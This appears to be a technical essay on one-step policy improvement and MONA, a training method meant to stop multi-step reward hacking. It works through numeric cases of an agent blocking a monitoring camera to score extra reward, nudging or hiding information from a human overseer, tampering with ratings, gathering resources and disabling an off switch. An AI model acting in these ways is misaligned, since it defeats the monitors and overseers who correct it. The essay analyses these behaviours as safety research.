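Some of the confusion comes from the word "greedy". As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, computer scientists use it for procedures that choose by local considerations and ignore that a choice may block better options later. Yet a policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal value function is optimal in the long run, because that function already combines the rewards of all future behavior into a number available at the current step. Q^β does the same for the return that follows if the demonstrator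 chooses the later actions.

### Three other things "myopic" can mean

The argument shows that the score accounts for later events, so it is not myopic in that sense. But researchers also use "myopic" to describe a way of training, an agent that does not count on its own later actions, and a way of thinking.

Training is myopic if the optimizer gives an action no credit for signals that arrive after it. One-step improvement has two stages, and credit travels backward only in the first, when the system learns Q^β. In SARSA, for example, the 10 points at the harvest first raise the estimated value of tending, which then raises the estimated value of planting. The second stage updates the policy using one learned value for each action in the current state, and needs no information about later states. The training is therefore myopic if "signal" means these learned values, but not if it means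 the original rewards.

"Short-sighted" can also mean that an agent does not count on its own later actions. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents with a discount rate of zero "time-limited myopic", and its main example is a system that imitates a human. Such a system never imitates badly now to make its imitation easier later. For instance, it would not give the human a simple plan just because it will then be easier to imitate her carrying it out. A discount rate of zero prevents this because it rules out every kind of investment in the future.

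The Q^β update rules out much less. The system will still accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, as it does when it plants for the diligent farmer. But the update is myopic in that it gives the system no credit for preparing something that only the system would finish, because the score assumes that the farmer makes all the later choices. If her later choices would closely resemble the system's, assuming that the system makes them gives a similar score. The two scores differ most where the system has improved on her most, as with the crop that she would neglect and the system would tend.

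Finally, "myopic" can describe a system that does not reason about the future when it chooses an action. The update doesn't determine whether the trained system does this. Two networks could give the same score to every action in the records, though one has memorized that planting is worth 6 points in this kind of field, while the other predicts how often the farmer will visit over the coming season and calculates the likely harvest. Both would have the same training loss, since training compares only their outputs with the targets. Their scores would differ in unfamiliar situations, for example if the farmer sold her watering can.

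If the records cover many different situations, memorizing them is harder, and a network that predicts consequences has an advantage over one that memorizes. Training on long-run returns may therefore encourage reasoning about the future, although the formula does not require it. Some versions of the method build such reasoning in, as Gray and colleagues' Diplomacy program does by simulating turns.

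A system trained without long-run returns may still think ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) points out that language models learn by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, and still write coherent paragraphs. A system trained only to imitate a farmer who plans her seasons might also learn to plan, because planning is one way to predict what she will do.

### Calling the Q-function a reward

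There is a simple objection to the claim that the update is far-sighted. Take the finished Q^β and call it the reward:

r_new(s,a) = Q^β(s,a)

With a discount factor of zero, a myopic agent with this reward takes the action with the highest Q^β in each state, exactly as the greedy update does. By the textbook definition, the update has therefore changed from far-sighted to myopic, even though its choices are the same.

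This is more than a trick with words, because Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method with the same structure. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its purpose is to keep AI systems from learning multi-step reward hacks, which are strategies that earn a high measured reward against the designers' intention and that need at least two of their steps together. A MONA policy satisfies

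π(s) = argmax over a of [ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) ]

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the action, and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula credits each action only with its own immediate reward and approval, not with any later ones, so it can account for later consequences only through r^A.

The formula leaves open what that estimate is. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the expected value of the next state if the demonstrator takes over from there:

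r^A(s,a) = γ E[V^β(s′)]

The sum r^I + r^A is then Q^β(s,a), and the MONA policy is the greedy one-step improvement over the demonstrator. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem to show that this policy does at least as well as the demonstrator in every state. They call the method a "1-step" improvement over the demonstrator and imitation a "0-step" improvement.

In the grain example, r^I is 2 for eating and 0 for planting. With the diligent farmer, r^A is 0 for eating and 6 for planting, so the system plants. It receives the 6 points as soon as it plants, so this part of its training does not require the harvest. With the careless farmer, r^A for planting is 1, and the system eats the seed.

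Approval can also assume that an optimal policy takes over after the current action. Farquhar and colleagues call approval ideal if it equals the expected value of the next state under that policy, and they prove that MONA then returns a policy that is optimal for the original task. Ideal approval for planting is 10 points however careless the farmer is, because an optimal policy would tend the crop. Ideal approval also favors tending, so the system plants the crop, tends it and gets the harvest, as it would under full-horizon RL, even though its discount factor is zero.

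The optimizer's discount factor therefore doesn't limit how distant the consequences that influence the resulting behavior can be. Similarly, a person might choose between two orchards by comparing today's prices. If those prices reflect other people's forecasts of the next twenty years of harvests, those harvests influence the buyer's choice even if the buyer never thinks about them.

Even so, the relabelling doesn't refute the argument in the previous pages, which is about what happens to the choice when the harvest changes. If the harvest grows, the correct value of r_new grows with it, and the choice can change just as before. To ignore the harvest, a rule would have to keep r_new at its old value, and r_new would then no longer equal Q^β.

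Farquhar and colleagues name both halves of their method in its title, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They also require that approval not depend on observing the action's outcome, a restriction that the formula does not contain. An overseer who forecasts the harvest meets this requirement, but one who waits for the harvest and reports the result as approval does not, even if both arrive at the same number. The two theorems apply in either case because they use only the numbers. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the choice of approval as an open problem. MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, and at the extreme the method becomes ordinary RL.

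### Turning approval into a long-run reward

The conversion also works in the opposite direction. Take any approval function M(s,a), which gives each action in each state a number, and a myopic agent that always chooses the action with the highest number. There is a reward for which full-horizon RL leads to the same choices:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′,a′)

In words, the new reward is the approval for this action minus the discounted approval for the best action in the next state. To see why it works, start from the equation that defines the optimal Q-function for R, known as the Bellman optimality equation:

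Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ]

When M replaces Q* in the equation, the term that R subtracts cancels the term that the equation adds. This leaves M(s,a) on both sides, so M solves the equation. If the task has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, the solution is unique, so M is the optimal Q-function for R. An agent that maximizes the long-run sum of R therefore chooses the actions with the highest M.

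The grain example shows what this reward looks like. Let M be the diligent farmer's Q^β, so that eating gets 2 and planting gets 6. In the planted field, tending gets 10 and neglect gets 0. The task ends after the harvest, so γ can be 1. The converted rewards are:

- R(eat) = 2 − 0 = 2
- R(plant) = 6 − 10 = −4
- R(tend) = 10 − 0 = 10
- R(neglect) = 0 − 0 = 0

A full-horizon agent that plants and then tends collects −4 + 10 = 6 points, which beats the 2 points for eating, so it plants. With the careless farmer, M(plant) is 1, so R(plant) is −9. Planting and then tending now earns only −9 + 10 = 1 point, so the agent eats the seed. In both cases, the agent makes the same choice as the Q^β update.

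Planting is worth 10 points to this agent because it would always tend the crop, compared with 6 or 1 if the farmer tends it. The converted reward's penalty for planting is exactly this difference. Full-horizon RL normally gives an agent credit for its own reliable later work, but here the reward cancels that credit in advance.

The same policy can come from a myopic optimizer with reward Q^β or from a full-horizon optimizer with reward R. If someone can choose the reward after seeing the policy, we can't infer anything about how the policy behaves from the discount factor.

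The equivalence has limits. Finding the reward of −4 for planting requires already having M, since that number can't be worked out by looking at a field. The equivalence also assumes ideal agents that find the exact optimum. In practice, the myopic learner has to learn one number for each action, while the full-horizon learner must discover that losing 4 points now leads to a gain of 10 later, which is harder if many other things happen in between. Both conversions also treat the scores as fixed functions. If an action can change how the overseer or the measuring equipment produces later scores, the two setups can give the agent different incentives.

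### What the word can still usefully mark

These conversions work by changing the reward, so the way to make "myopic" informative again is to fix the reward first. In the grain task the original rewards are 2 points for eating and 10 for a harvest. With these fixed, one can change either the size of the harvest or how well the system itself would tend a crop, while the farmer's own habits stay the same:

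| Rule | Can a bigger harvest change the choice to plant or eat? | Can better tending by the system change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate reward | No | No |
| Highest Q^β | Yes | No |
| Full-horizon RL | Yes | Yes |

The second column of answers shows a sense of "myopic" that still applies after the relabelling. If the system chooses between planting and eating by the highest Q^β, its choice does not depend on how it will act afterward. Farquhar and colleagues describe their method similarly, saying that the agent at one time is indifferent to the results of the same agent at a later time. This property also depends on stopping after one evaluation. If the updated policy were evaluated too, the scores would reflect the system's own perfect tending, so planting would get its full 10 points and the system would plant even when the demonstrator had been careless.

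Other methods fall in between, since an optimizer can count on some of its own later actions without counting on all of them. Farquhar and colleagues describe M-step myopia (M here is a number of steps, not the approval function above), in which the agent optimizes the rewards of the next M steps together and approval covers everything after that. Suppose the system decides whether to plant and then whether to tend. If it optimizes both decisions together and the farmer's continuation value applies only from the tended field onward, planting is worth 10 points no matter how careless she is, so including one more of its own decisions is enough for the system to find the best plan.

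Farquhar and colleagues expect a longer optimization horizon to produce more capable systems with more room for multi-step reward hacks, but they show that this is only a rule of thumb. In a small example in their appendix, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the action that looks better over two steps is much worse over the whole task. Similarly, the first step of a long reward hack might happen to earn reward within a short horizon, and a myopic agent would then take it. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. They also think them very unlikely in the real world, which is plausible, though they cannot prove it.

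Knowing that a system does not count on its own later actions is not enough to predict its behavior. An agent that starts from the careless farmer eats the seed when approval is the farmer's continuation value, but plants and tends the crop like a full-horizon agent when approval is ideal. Both optimizers are myopic in the same sense and differ only in who is assumed to look after the crop when actions are scored. A useful description of a myopic method therefore has to include whose later behavior is assumed in the score, and whether the score comes from a person's forecast or from recorded outcomes.

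## Which incentives come in with the demonstrator's Q-function

Because Q^β counts later rewards, an action can get a high score by changing something those rewards depend on. In the grain task, that is the crop. It could also be a camera that checks the work, or the demonstrator herself, whose later choices affect the score just as the weather does. Whether changing any of these raises the score depends on who acts after the system and on how the designers obtain the score.

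### Control incentives and the path criterion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows how to identify an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for utility (the score the agent maximizes), and nodes for other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. In one example, a system recommends posts to a user. The posts affect her opinions, and the posts and opinions both affect the number of clicks, which is the utility.

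An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable and its action can affect the score through that variable. A recommender has no control incentive over the opinions the user held before she saw any posts. Those opinions affect her clicks, so control over them would be useful, but no recommendation can change them.

The formal test changes one effect of a decision and leaves the others alone. Take the best decision, keep everything else it brings about, and give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is a control incentive over X if this changes the expected utility:

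E[ U, with X as it would be under d ] ≠ E[ U ]

If several policies are equally good, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. The recommender may therefore get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

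If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means only that some numbers would produce an incentive, and the criterion doesn't show how strong it would be. The best policy might drastically change a variable as a side effect, but there is no control incentive over that variable without a path from it to the score. An incentive also doesn't establish why an agent acted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable.

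The criterion covers a single decision, while most tasks have many. The usual solution is to fix a policy for the later decisions and treat those decisions as part of the environment. Q^β fixes the demonstrator's policy, and full-horizon RL fixes the agent's own. The paths from the action to the score therefore differ, even though the world is the same.

### Three diagrams for one action

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a small grid world based on a 2015 toy model by Armstrong. An agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera monitors the hole. The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push in more boxes, each earning another point of measured reward.

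Consider the decision whether to block the camera. Its score can come about in three ways:

| Scoring method | Path from the action to the score |
|---|---|
| Full-horizon RL | block → covered camera → the system's own later pushes → reward |
| Live rollout of the human | block → covered camera → the human's later pushes → reward |
| Fixed table of Q^β | block → number in the table |

With full-horizon RL, an action can affect the score through any later state or reward. Blocking the camera raises the score because the system itself will take advantage of the blocked camera.

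In a live rollout, as in Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe, the system acts once and the human finishes the task. The total reward from then on becomes the score for the system's action. That score therefore depends on the human's later choices instead of the system's own, and on everything that affects her choices, such as what she can see, what she believes about the task and which tools she can reach.

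With a fixed table, the designers use old records to compute a number for every action in every state, and they never change these numbers. Blocking still affects the camera and the human, but no arrow leads from either of them to the score. By the path criterion, the system therefore has no control incentive over anything that happens after its action.

The table may still lead the system to block the camera. If something blocked the camera in some of the old episodes, and the demonstrator often pushed in a second box afterward, the table's value for blocking includes the points from that box. The system then makes the same choice as under live rollouts.

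Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a redesign of their recommender. The designers reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts instead of actual clicks, which removes the path from posts to reward through the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts on her opinions. It could do this by predicting the clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. A table of Q^β, by contrast, averages complete returns, so it includes all the influence that earlier actions had on the demonstrator in the records.

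The table contains only old episodes, so a new way of influencing the human can't earn points from it. The table also doesn't reflect later changes in the human. If she has since learned to check the camera, live rollouts will lower the score for blocking it, but the table will keep the old score.

These differences are smaller in practice. A neural network usually replaces the table, and it could score a new trick highly because it resembles an old one that worked. A path also reappears if the system's actions can alter the stored numbers, or if the designers update the records with behavior from a human the system has already influenced.

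Leaving a path of influence out of an agent's score doesn't stop the agent from having that influence. In an example from *counterfactual control incentives*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a recommender would get the most clicks by showing panda posts, partly because the first one changes the user's opinion. A recommender whose score leaves out that change shows cat posts instead. It puts less effort into manipulating the user than one that maximizes clicks would, but the cat posts may still change her opinions.

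### What MONA's incentive theorem assumes

Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to prove their main result about incentives, Theorem 3.1. They number the states so that action aᵢ directly affects state sᵢ. When a MONA agent takes action aᵢ, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, the immediate reward rᵢ^I and the approval rᵢ^A, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all states and rewards from sᵢ and rᵢ to the end of the task.

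The proof traces paths along the arrows of the causal diagram. In ordinary RL, the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → r leads through every later state to a reward that counts toward the objective. In MONA, the only paths to utility are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ^I and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ^A, and no arrow leads from later states to either of these reward nodes.

The theorem therefore assumes that approval does not depend on what happens later. This assumption fails if the overseer lets someone finish the task and reports the result as her approval. The diagram then needs arrows from the later states and rewards into rᵢ^A, which restore the paths through the future. The optimizer is as myopic as before, but it can now gain by influencing whoever finishes the task.

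The policy improvement guarantee still holds because it depends only on the Q-values. Theorem 3.1 also depends on how those values are obtained, so an overseer keeps both guarantees only if she accurately forecasts how she would continue instead of actually continuing.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this case in a list of ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe. Forecasts of how the overseer would finish the task come first, and simulations in which she actually finishes it come fourth. They expect the simulations to prevent reward hacks that she is very unlikely to complete, but not those she might complete without realizing it. If the agent can nudge her toward certain actions, it has an incentive to start a hack and nudge her into finishing it. In their experiment with loan applications, a language model learned to exploit a frozen decision maker in a similar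 way.

Even without rollouts, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for its current action. Suppose a supervisor would give 3 points to an honest action and 1 point to an action that tampers with the rating form, and that tampering adds 5 points to every rating entered afterward. If she rates each action after the agent takes it, tampering gets 6 points and honesty gets 3, but if she rates a description of the action beforehand, tampering gets only 1.

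In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) get a similar effect without making the system wait for the demonstrator. Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. If tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount, it no longer favors the actions that caused it, and the average update is the same as if nobody had tampered. In a simulated 3D environment, standard RL agents learned to tamper and the decoupled agents did not. The researchers acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering do not shift all ratings equally.

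The first of these defenses doesn't work for a live rollout, because the action can't be scored until the human has dealt with its consequences. Asking about a different action doesn't help either, since someone has to take that action, and the human has to experience its effects, before it can be scored.

Uesato and colleagues also distinguish the direction of each policy update from the policy that training eventually reaches. One-step improvement makes only one update, so only the direction of that update matters, and how strongly it favors a reward hack depends on the specific numerical values.

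### The camera in numbers

A simplified version of the camera task has a single decision for the system, which is whether to block the camera before the human takes over. Blocking costs 0.1 points. The first box in the hole earns 1 point, and the human always pushes it in. A second box earns another point, but only if something blocks the camera. In that case she pushes the second box in with probability p. There is no discounting, so

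Q^β(leave the camera) = 1

Q^β(block) = −0.1 + 1 + p = 0.9 + p

The update blocks the camera only if p exceeds 0.1. If the human pushes in a second box 5% of the time, blocking scores 0.95 and not blocking scores 1, so the update leaves the camera alone. Full-horizon RL always blocks, because it scores blocking at 1.9 on the assumption that the system will push in both boxes itself. With this demonstrator, scoring actions as if the human will take over afterwards prevents the hack, even though the measured reward is wrong and nobody has noticed.

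The protection depends on her habits, though, not on whether she understands the problem or disapproves of it. She might push in the second box because she likes an empty floor, without ever looking at the camera. If she does so half the time, blocking the camera scores 1.4 and the updated policy blocks it.

The designers also have to estimate p from the episodes in which something blocked the camera, and there may not be many. If there are 20 such episodes and the true p is 0.05, there is about a 7.5% chance that the human pushed in a second box in at least three of them. The estimate would then be 0.15 or more, and blocking the camera would appear worthwhile.

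Now give the system a third option. It blocks the camera and also leaves the second box right beside the hole, where the human is likely to push it in. This costs another 0.1 points and raises p from 0.05 to 0.5:

Q^β(block and nudge) = −0.2 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.3

The table compares the three options. The last column uses the reward that Farquhar and colleagues define as ideal in their version of the task, where the second box subtracts a point instead of adding one.

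| Action | Measured score, human continues | Measured score, system continues | Intended score, human continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the camera | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Block and nudge | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The update nudges the human, which raises its measured score by 0.3 compared with leaving the camera alone and lowers the intended score by 0.7. A full-horizon agent doesn't nudge her, because it can push in the second box itself and would lose 0.1 points by nudging. So in this task, human continuation removes the incentive to prepare for the system's own later actions but introduces an incentive to influence the human.

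The formal test confirms this. The best decision scores 1.3. If the human's tendency to push in the second box were what it would have been without the nudge, and everything else stayed the same, the score would be 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. The scores differ, so there is a control incentive over her tendency.

### Taking the human's reaction out of the score

The same calculation suggests a remedy, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for what they call delicate parts of the state. These are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs are. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. The action's effects along all other paths still count.

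If the default is to leave the camera alone and the human's tendency is the delicate part, the nudge is worth 0.85 points and blocking by itself is worth 0.95. Leaving the camera alone is worth 1, so it is the best option.

This works only because the system had to influence her for the hack to raise its score. If she already pushes in the second box half the time, blocking still scores 1.4 without influencing her, because it changes what the camera sees. To remove that incentive, the designers would also have to cut the path through the camera, so they would first have to suspect that the camera could be exploited.

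Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also note that experiments generally can't reveal these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a model of how the delicate part would have developed. An agent with no incentive to change people's beliefs may still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They call proving stability an open challenge. They also cite Armstrong and Gorman's warning that an agent may systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to influence, if that variable carries information about the utility.

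### Resources, shutdown and influence over the human

Safety researchers often discuss three goals that would help an agent with almost any task: acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and influencing people. Q^β gives different incentives for each. The conclusions below are derived from its definition, not from experiments. They assume exact scores, and the numbers are invented.

**Resources** are valuable to the extent that the human would use them. Suppose the help-desk system can obtain administrator rights for every computer in the company. The time this takes lowers the score by 1 point, and full use of the rights would raise it by 20. The worker would use them fully only 3% of the time, so obtaining them changes the score by −1 + 0.03 × 20 = −0.4 points, and the updated system doesn't do it. A full-horizon agent that would use the rights itself gains 19 points. Ordering a box of spare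 parts might also lower the score by 1 point, but raise it by 5 if the worker uses the parts, which she does 60% of the time. The net change is −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2 points, so the updated system orders the box.

The score therefore favors resources that people like the demonstrator use anyway. Resources that produce returns without any further decision, such as money in a savings account, count in full. Very large resources are harder to judge. There is no record of what the worker would do with control over the company's entire budget, so any estimate would be an extrapolation.

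**Avoiding shutdown** is worth nothing if the human takes over afterwards. The score is calculated as if she makes every later decision, so it doesn't depend on whether the system is still running by then. If disabling the off switch carries a 0.5-point penalty, the score falls by that amount with no benefit to offset it. Under full-horizon RL, disabling the switch could be worthwhile. Suppose the remaining work would earn 50 points if the system did it and 40 if the human did. The system would lose 10 points from a certain shutdown, so disabling the switch would bring a net gain of 9.5.

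This result depends on the human being able to steer the robot after a shutdown. If shutdown stops the robot too, nobody finishes the work and her 40 points are lost. With a 10% chance of such a shutdown, disabling the switch gains an expected 4 points, minus any points lost in disabling it. There is a smaller incentive to prevent shutdown if the demonstrator regularly used the system as a tool, because losing it would make her later work worse. The starting policy can also contain self-protective behavior copied from people, who protect their jobs. If the human can take over, the update shouldn't strengthen that behavior, but a soft update doesn't remove it completely.

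**Influence over the human** is valuable whenever a different choice by her would earn more. There is an upper limit to what it can add from a given next state s′:

γ [ V*(s′) − V^β(s′) ]

Here V* is the value of s′ if someone acts optimally from then on. With the camera blocked and p at 0.05, the optimal continuation is worth 2 points and the human's is worth 1.05, so influencing her can add at most 0.95 points. The further her behavior falls short of the maximum measured reward, the more changing it can add. A given shortfall counts the same in the formula whether it comes from carelessness or from her refusal to exploit a blocked camera.

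Many kinds of influence are harmless or useful. If the farmer tends only one crop in ten, planting scores 1 point and eating the seed scores 2. Suppose the system plants the seed and hangs the watering can on her door, at a cost of 0.5 points, so that she tends the crop 40% of the time. Planting with this reminder scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the update chooses it. Most people would call the reminder helpful. The score credits it in the same way as the badly placed box, and the two cases differ only in the quality of the measured reward.

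The system can also have an incentive to withhold information. If the human would move the obstruction as soon as she noticed it, an action that hides it from her could score as high as a nudge. The system doesn't need to be present later, because hiding the obstruction affects what she does after the system has finished.

### How much fits into one action

All these calculations assume that the human takes over after one action, but they don't specify how much a single action can do. Suppose one command makes the robot block the camera and push both boxes into the hole. That command's Q^β is 1.9 whatever p is, because the robot finishes the hack before the human makes any decision.

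Smaller actions leave more of the hack to her. Take the demonstrator who pushes in a second box half the time, so that blocking scores 1.4. Now split the blocking move into two halves that cost 0.05 each, and assume that she would complete a half-finished block only 2% of the time. The first half then scores

−0.05 + 1 + 0.02 × (−0.05 + 0.5) = 0.959

That is less than 1, so the system doesn't start. The demonstrator, the camera and the rewards are the same as before.

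In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the environment gives a reward or a response that the policy could react to. By this definition, an entire email or program is one action if the system writes it without interruption. With 50,000 possible tokens at each position, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. An optimizer that gives each whole text a single score can favor combinations of sentences that work only together.

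Even a weak search can matter when the text affects the human. Suppose that, in the camera task, the system can send her a message when it blocks the camera, with no extra penalty. The wording changes p slightly, with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across the system's drafts. With an average draft, blocking scores 0.96. The best of ten drafts raises p to about 0.09 and the score to 0.99, which is still below 1. The best of a hundred raises p to about 0.11 and the score to 1.01. Choosing among enough drafts by what she does afterward is enough to push the score above 1, even though nobody wrote any of them to manipulate her.

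Such a message is also easier to check than a sequence of actions with the same effect. A reviewer can read all of it before the system sends it, whereas later actions in a sequence may depend on events that haven't happened yet. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect a series of steps to be harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, though they think very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one action, such as writing a program that recognizes the expected test cases and returns memorized answers.

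They advise making steps no larger than the overseers can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one step. A step could be long for a weak system, but the limit might be very tight for a strongly superhuman one, and they don't know where it would be.

A variant of their camera task gives some evidence on step size. It has four semi-transparent boxes, and the agent needs one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the version. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could optimize without learning it. Farquhar and colleagues take this to mean that steps can be larger when hacks are more complex. That is plausible, since optimizing several small steps together resembles taking one large step, but designers would have to know how complex the simplest hack is. They can count the boxes in a grid world,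 but elsewhere they have to guess. If they guess too cautiously, they also lose useful plans, because a good plan with several steps then depends more on whether the human would continue it.

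## When the improved policy, not the human, takes the later steps

Q^β is the expected return if the human takes over after one action by the system. In most deployments, the system instead follows its updated policy at every step, so Q^β assumes later actions that the human won't take.

### One action or all of them

The forecast is right for some uses. A company might let the system decide only whether to restart a slow laptop or diagnose it, while the help-desk worker does everything else on the ticket. If she works as she did in the records, the average return on these tickets will be Q^β. But if she asks the system about every decision and always follows its advice, its policy has replaced hers, even though she still carries out the steps herself.

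In the camera task, the two uses give very different results. Suppose the human pushes in a second box one time in five when something blocks the camera (p = 0.2). Blocking the camera then scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and leaving it alone scores 1, so the greedy policy blocks it.

If the human then takes over, the average result is 1.1, as forecast. If the system also decides about the second box, it compares 1 point for pushing with 0 for stopping, so it pushes every time. The table is based on the assumption that the human, acting alone, blocks the camera in 1% of episodes.

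| Who decides | Average measured score | Average intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes both decisions | 1.001 | 0.997 |
| System decides about the camera, human about the second box | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| System makes both decisions | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The last intended score is +1 for the first box, −1 for the second and −0.1 for blocking. The system never gave blocking a score of 1.9. It blocked the camera because of what the human might do afterwards, and then did more with the blocked camera than she would have.

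With exact scores, the measured forecast can only be too low. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that V^π(s′) ≥ V^β(s′) in every next state, so for any action

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)] ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[V^β(s′)] = Q^β(s,a).

The intended score has no such guarantee. Designers who watch only the measured score would see the system beat its forecast by 0.8 points and might be pleased. They would also see it beat its forecast in the grain task, where planting for the diligent farmer is forecast to earn 6 but earns 10 because the system always tends the crop. Beating the forecast is evidence that the system handles later steps differently from the demonstrator, but somebody has to look at what the system does to find out whether the difference is good.

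### Finishing a hack it would not start

At p = 0.05, blocking scores 0.95, so the greedy update leaves the camera alone. But the updated policy also applies in states the system did not cause. Suppose a delivery leaves a crate in front of the camera in one episode in fifty. The human pushes in the second box in one in twenty of those episodes, or once in a thousand episodes overall. The system does so whenever the crate is there. In an episode with a crate, the system earns 2 measured points and 0 intended points, while the human averages 1.05 measured points and 0.95 intended points.

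Assuming the human takes the later steps therefore protects against preparing the hack, but not against exploiting an existing opportunity. Once something blocks the camera, the reward for the second box is immediate, so no assumption about the human's later choices reduces it.

A soft update is less extreme. It raises the chance of pushing in the second box from 5% to 28% at λ = 0.5, and to 74% at λ = 0.25. It also does less damage at p = 0.2. If the human blocks the camera in 1% of episodes, the update at λ = 0.5 raises this to only 1.2%, because blocking has a small advantage. Pushing in the second box has a much larger advantage, so its probability rises from 20% to 65%. The complete hack then happens in about 0.8% of episodes instead of 0.2%, but it is still rare, mainly because the human seldom blocks the camera.

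These results are for a single update. If the designers evaluated the new policy and improved it again, blocking would be worth 1.9 even at p = 0.05, and the policy would start the hack too after the second update.

### The states that supply the gain

The performance difference lemma shows where the extra 0.8 points come from. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the lemma both as a sum along the new policy's path and as an equivalent sum over states, where each state is weighted by how often the new policy visits it, with later visits discounted.

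At p = 0.2, the human's average value at the start is 1.001, so blocking has an advantage of 1.1 − 1.001 = 0.099. Once something blocks the camera and the first box is in the hole, her average value is 0.2 and pushing in the second box is worth 1, so pushing it in has an advantage of 0.8. The two advantages add up to 0.899, the difference between 1.9 and 1.001.

Almost nine-tenths of the gain comes from a state that the human reaches in one episode out of a hundred. If the second decision were weighted by how often she visits that state, it would contribute only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 points, and the predicted gain would be 0.107 instead of 0.899. The lemma also holds for the intended reward, where the two advantages are −0.297 and −0.8, so most of the harm also comes from the state she rarely visits.

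So far the scores have been exact. With estimated scores, rare states cause a second problem, which Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, call a chicken-and-egg problem. To improve a policy safely, one needs accurate values in the states that the new policy will visit, but the new policy doesn't exist until someone has used the values to compute it.Sandhu and Parr prove a simple bound. Let Â be the average estimated advantage of the new policy's actions, and ε the average size of the errors in the estimated Q-values, both taken over the states and actions of the new policy. Then

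(Â − ε)/(1−γ) ≤ J(π) − J(β) ≤ (Â + ε)/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, an estimated advantage of 0.02 and an average error of 0.03, the true gain is between −1 and 5 points. The formula does not include the error in the states the demonstrator visits, so estimates that are perfect along her own paths can still produce a worse policy.

The mismatch can grow quickly with the length of the task. If the new policy takes ten actions in a row that the demonstrator takes 20% of the time each, only about one in ten million of her episodes follows the same path. Unless other routes lead to the same states, the scores for the last steps on that path are extrapolations.

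One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one, but improvement is then guaranteed only for tiny changes. Practitioners accept much larger ones. Sandhu and Parr note that two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, make updates at least twenty times too large for the guarantee to apply.

Sandhu and Parr propose changing the data instead. Their method keeps evaluating the same target policy while a second policy collects the experience and moves step by step toward the planned update. It adopts the update only when the value estimates have stopped changing much, a proxy for their accuracy. On Atari games and simulated robots, the method did as well as PPO or better while making much larger updates.

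With a human demonstrator, the equivalent would be to let the new policy act until it reaches unfamiliar states and then have her take over, much as the expert does in Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe. This takes her time, but it would show what she does in a room with a blocked camera. It would not close the gap between 1.1 and 1.9, because that gap appeared even with exact values. More data make Q^β a better forecast of what happens if the human continues, but the improved policy still takes the later steps.

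### Forecasting the system's own continuation

The designers could instead try to estimate what the system will achieve if it keeps acting, but this is hard with only the human's records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues took 90 policies from different points in the training of a simulated running robot. For each policy, they trained a new value estimate on fresh data from a copy of the behavior policy and compared the estimates with what the policy achieved when it ran. The errors tended to be larger for policies further from the behavior policy. The estimates were better for policies close to the behavior policy, but for those Q^β was already about as useful as a new estimate. The human's records are therefore least able to correct the forecast from Q^β when the system's policy is far from the human's, which is when the forecast needs the most correction.

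A correct forecast would also remove the protection that Q^β gives at p = 0.05, because blocking would then score 1.9, as it does under full-horizon RL.

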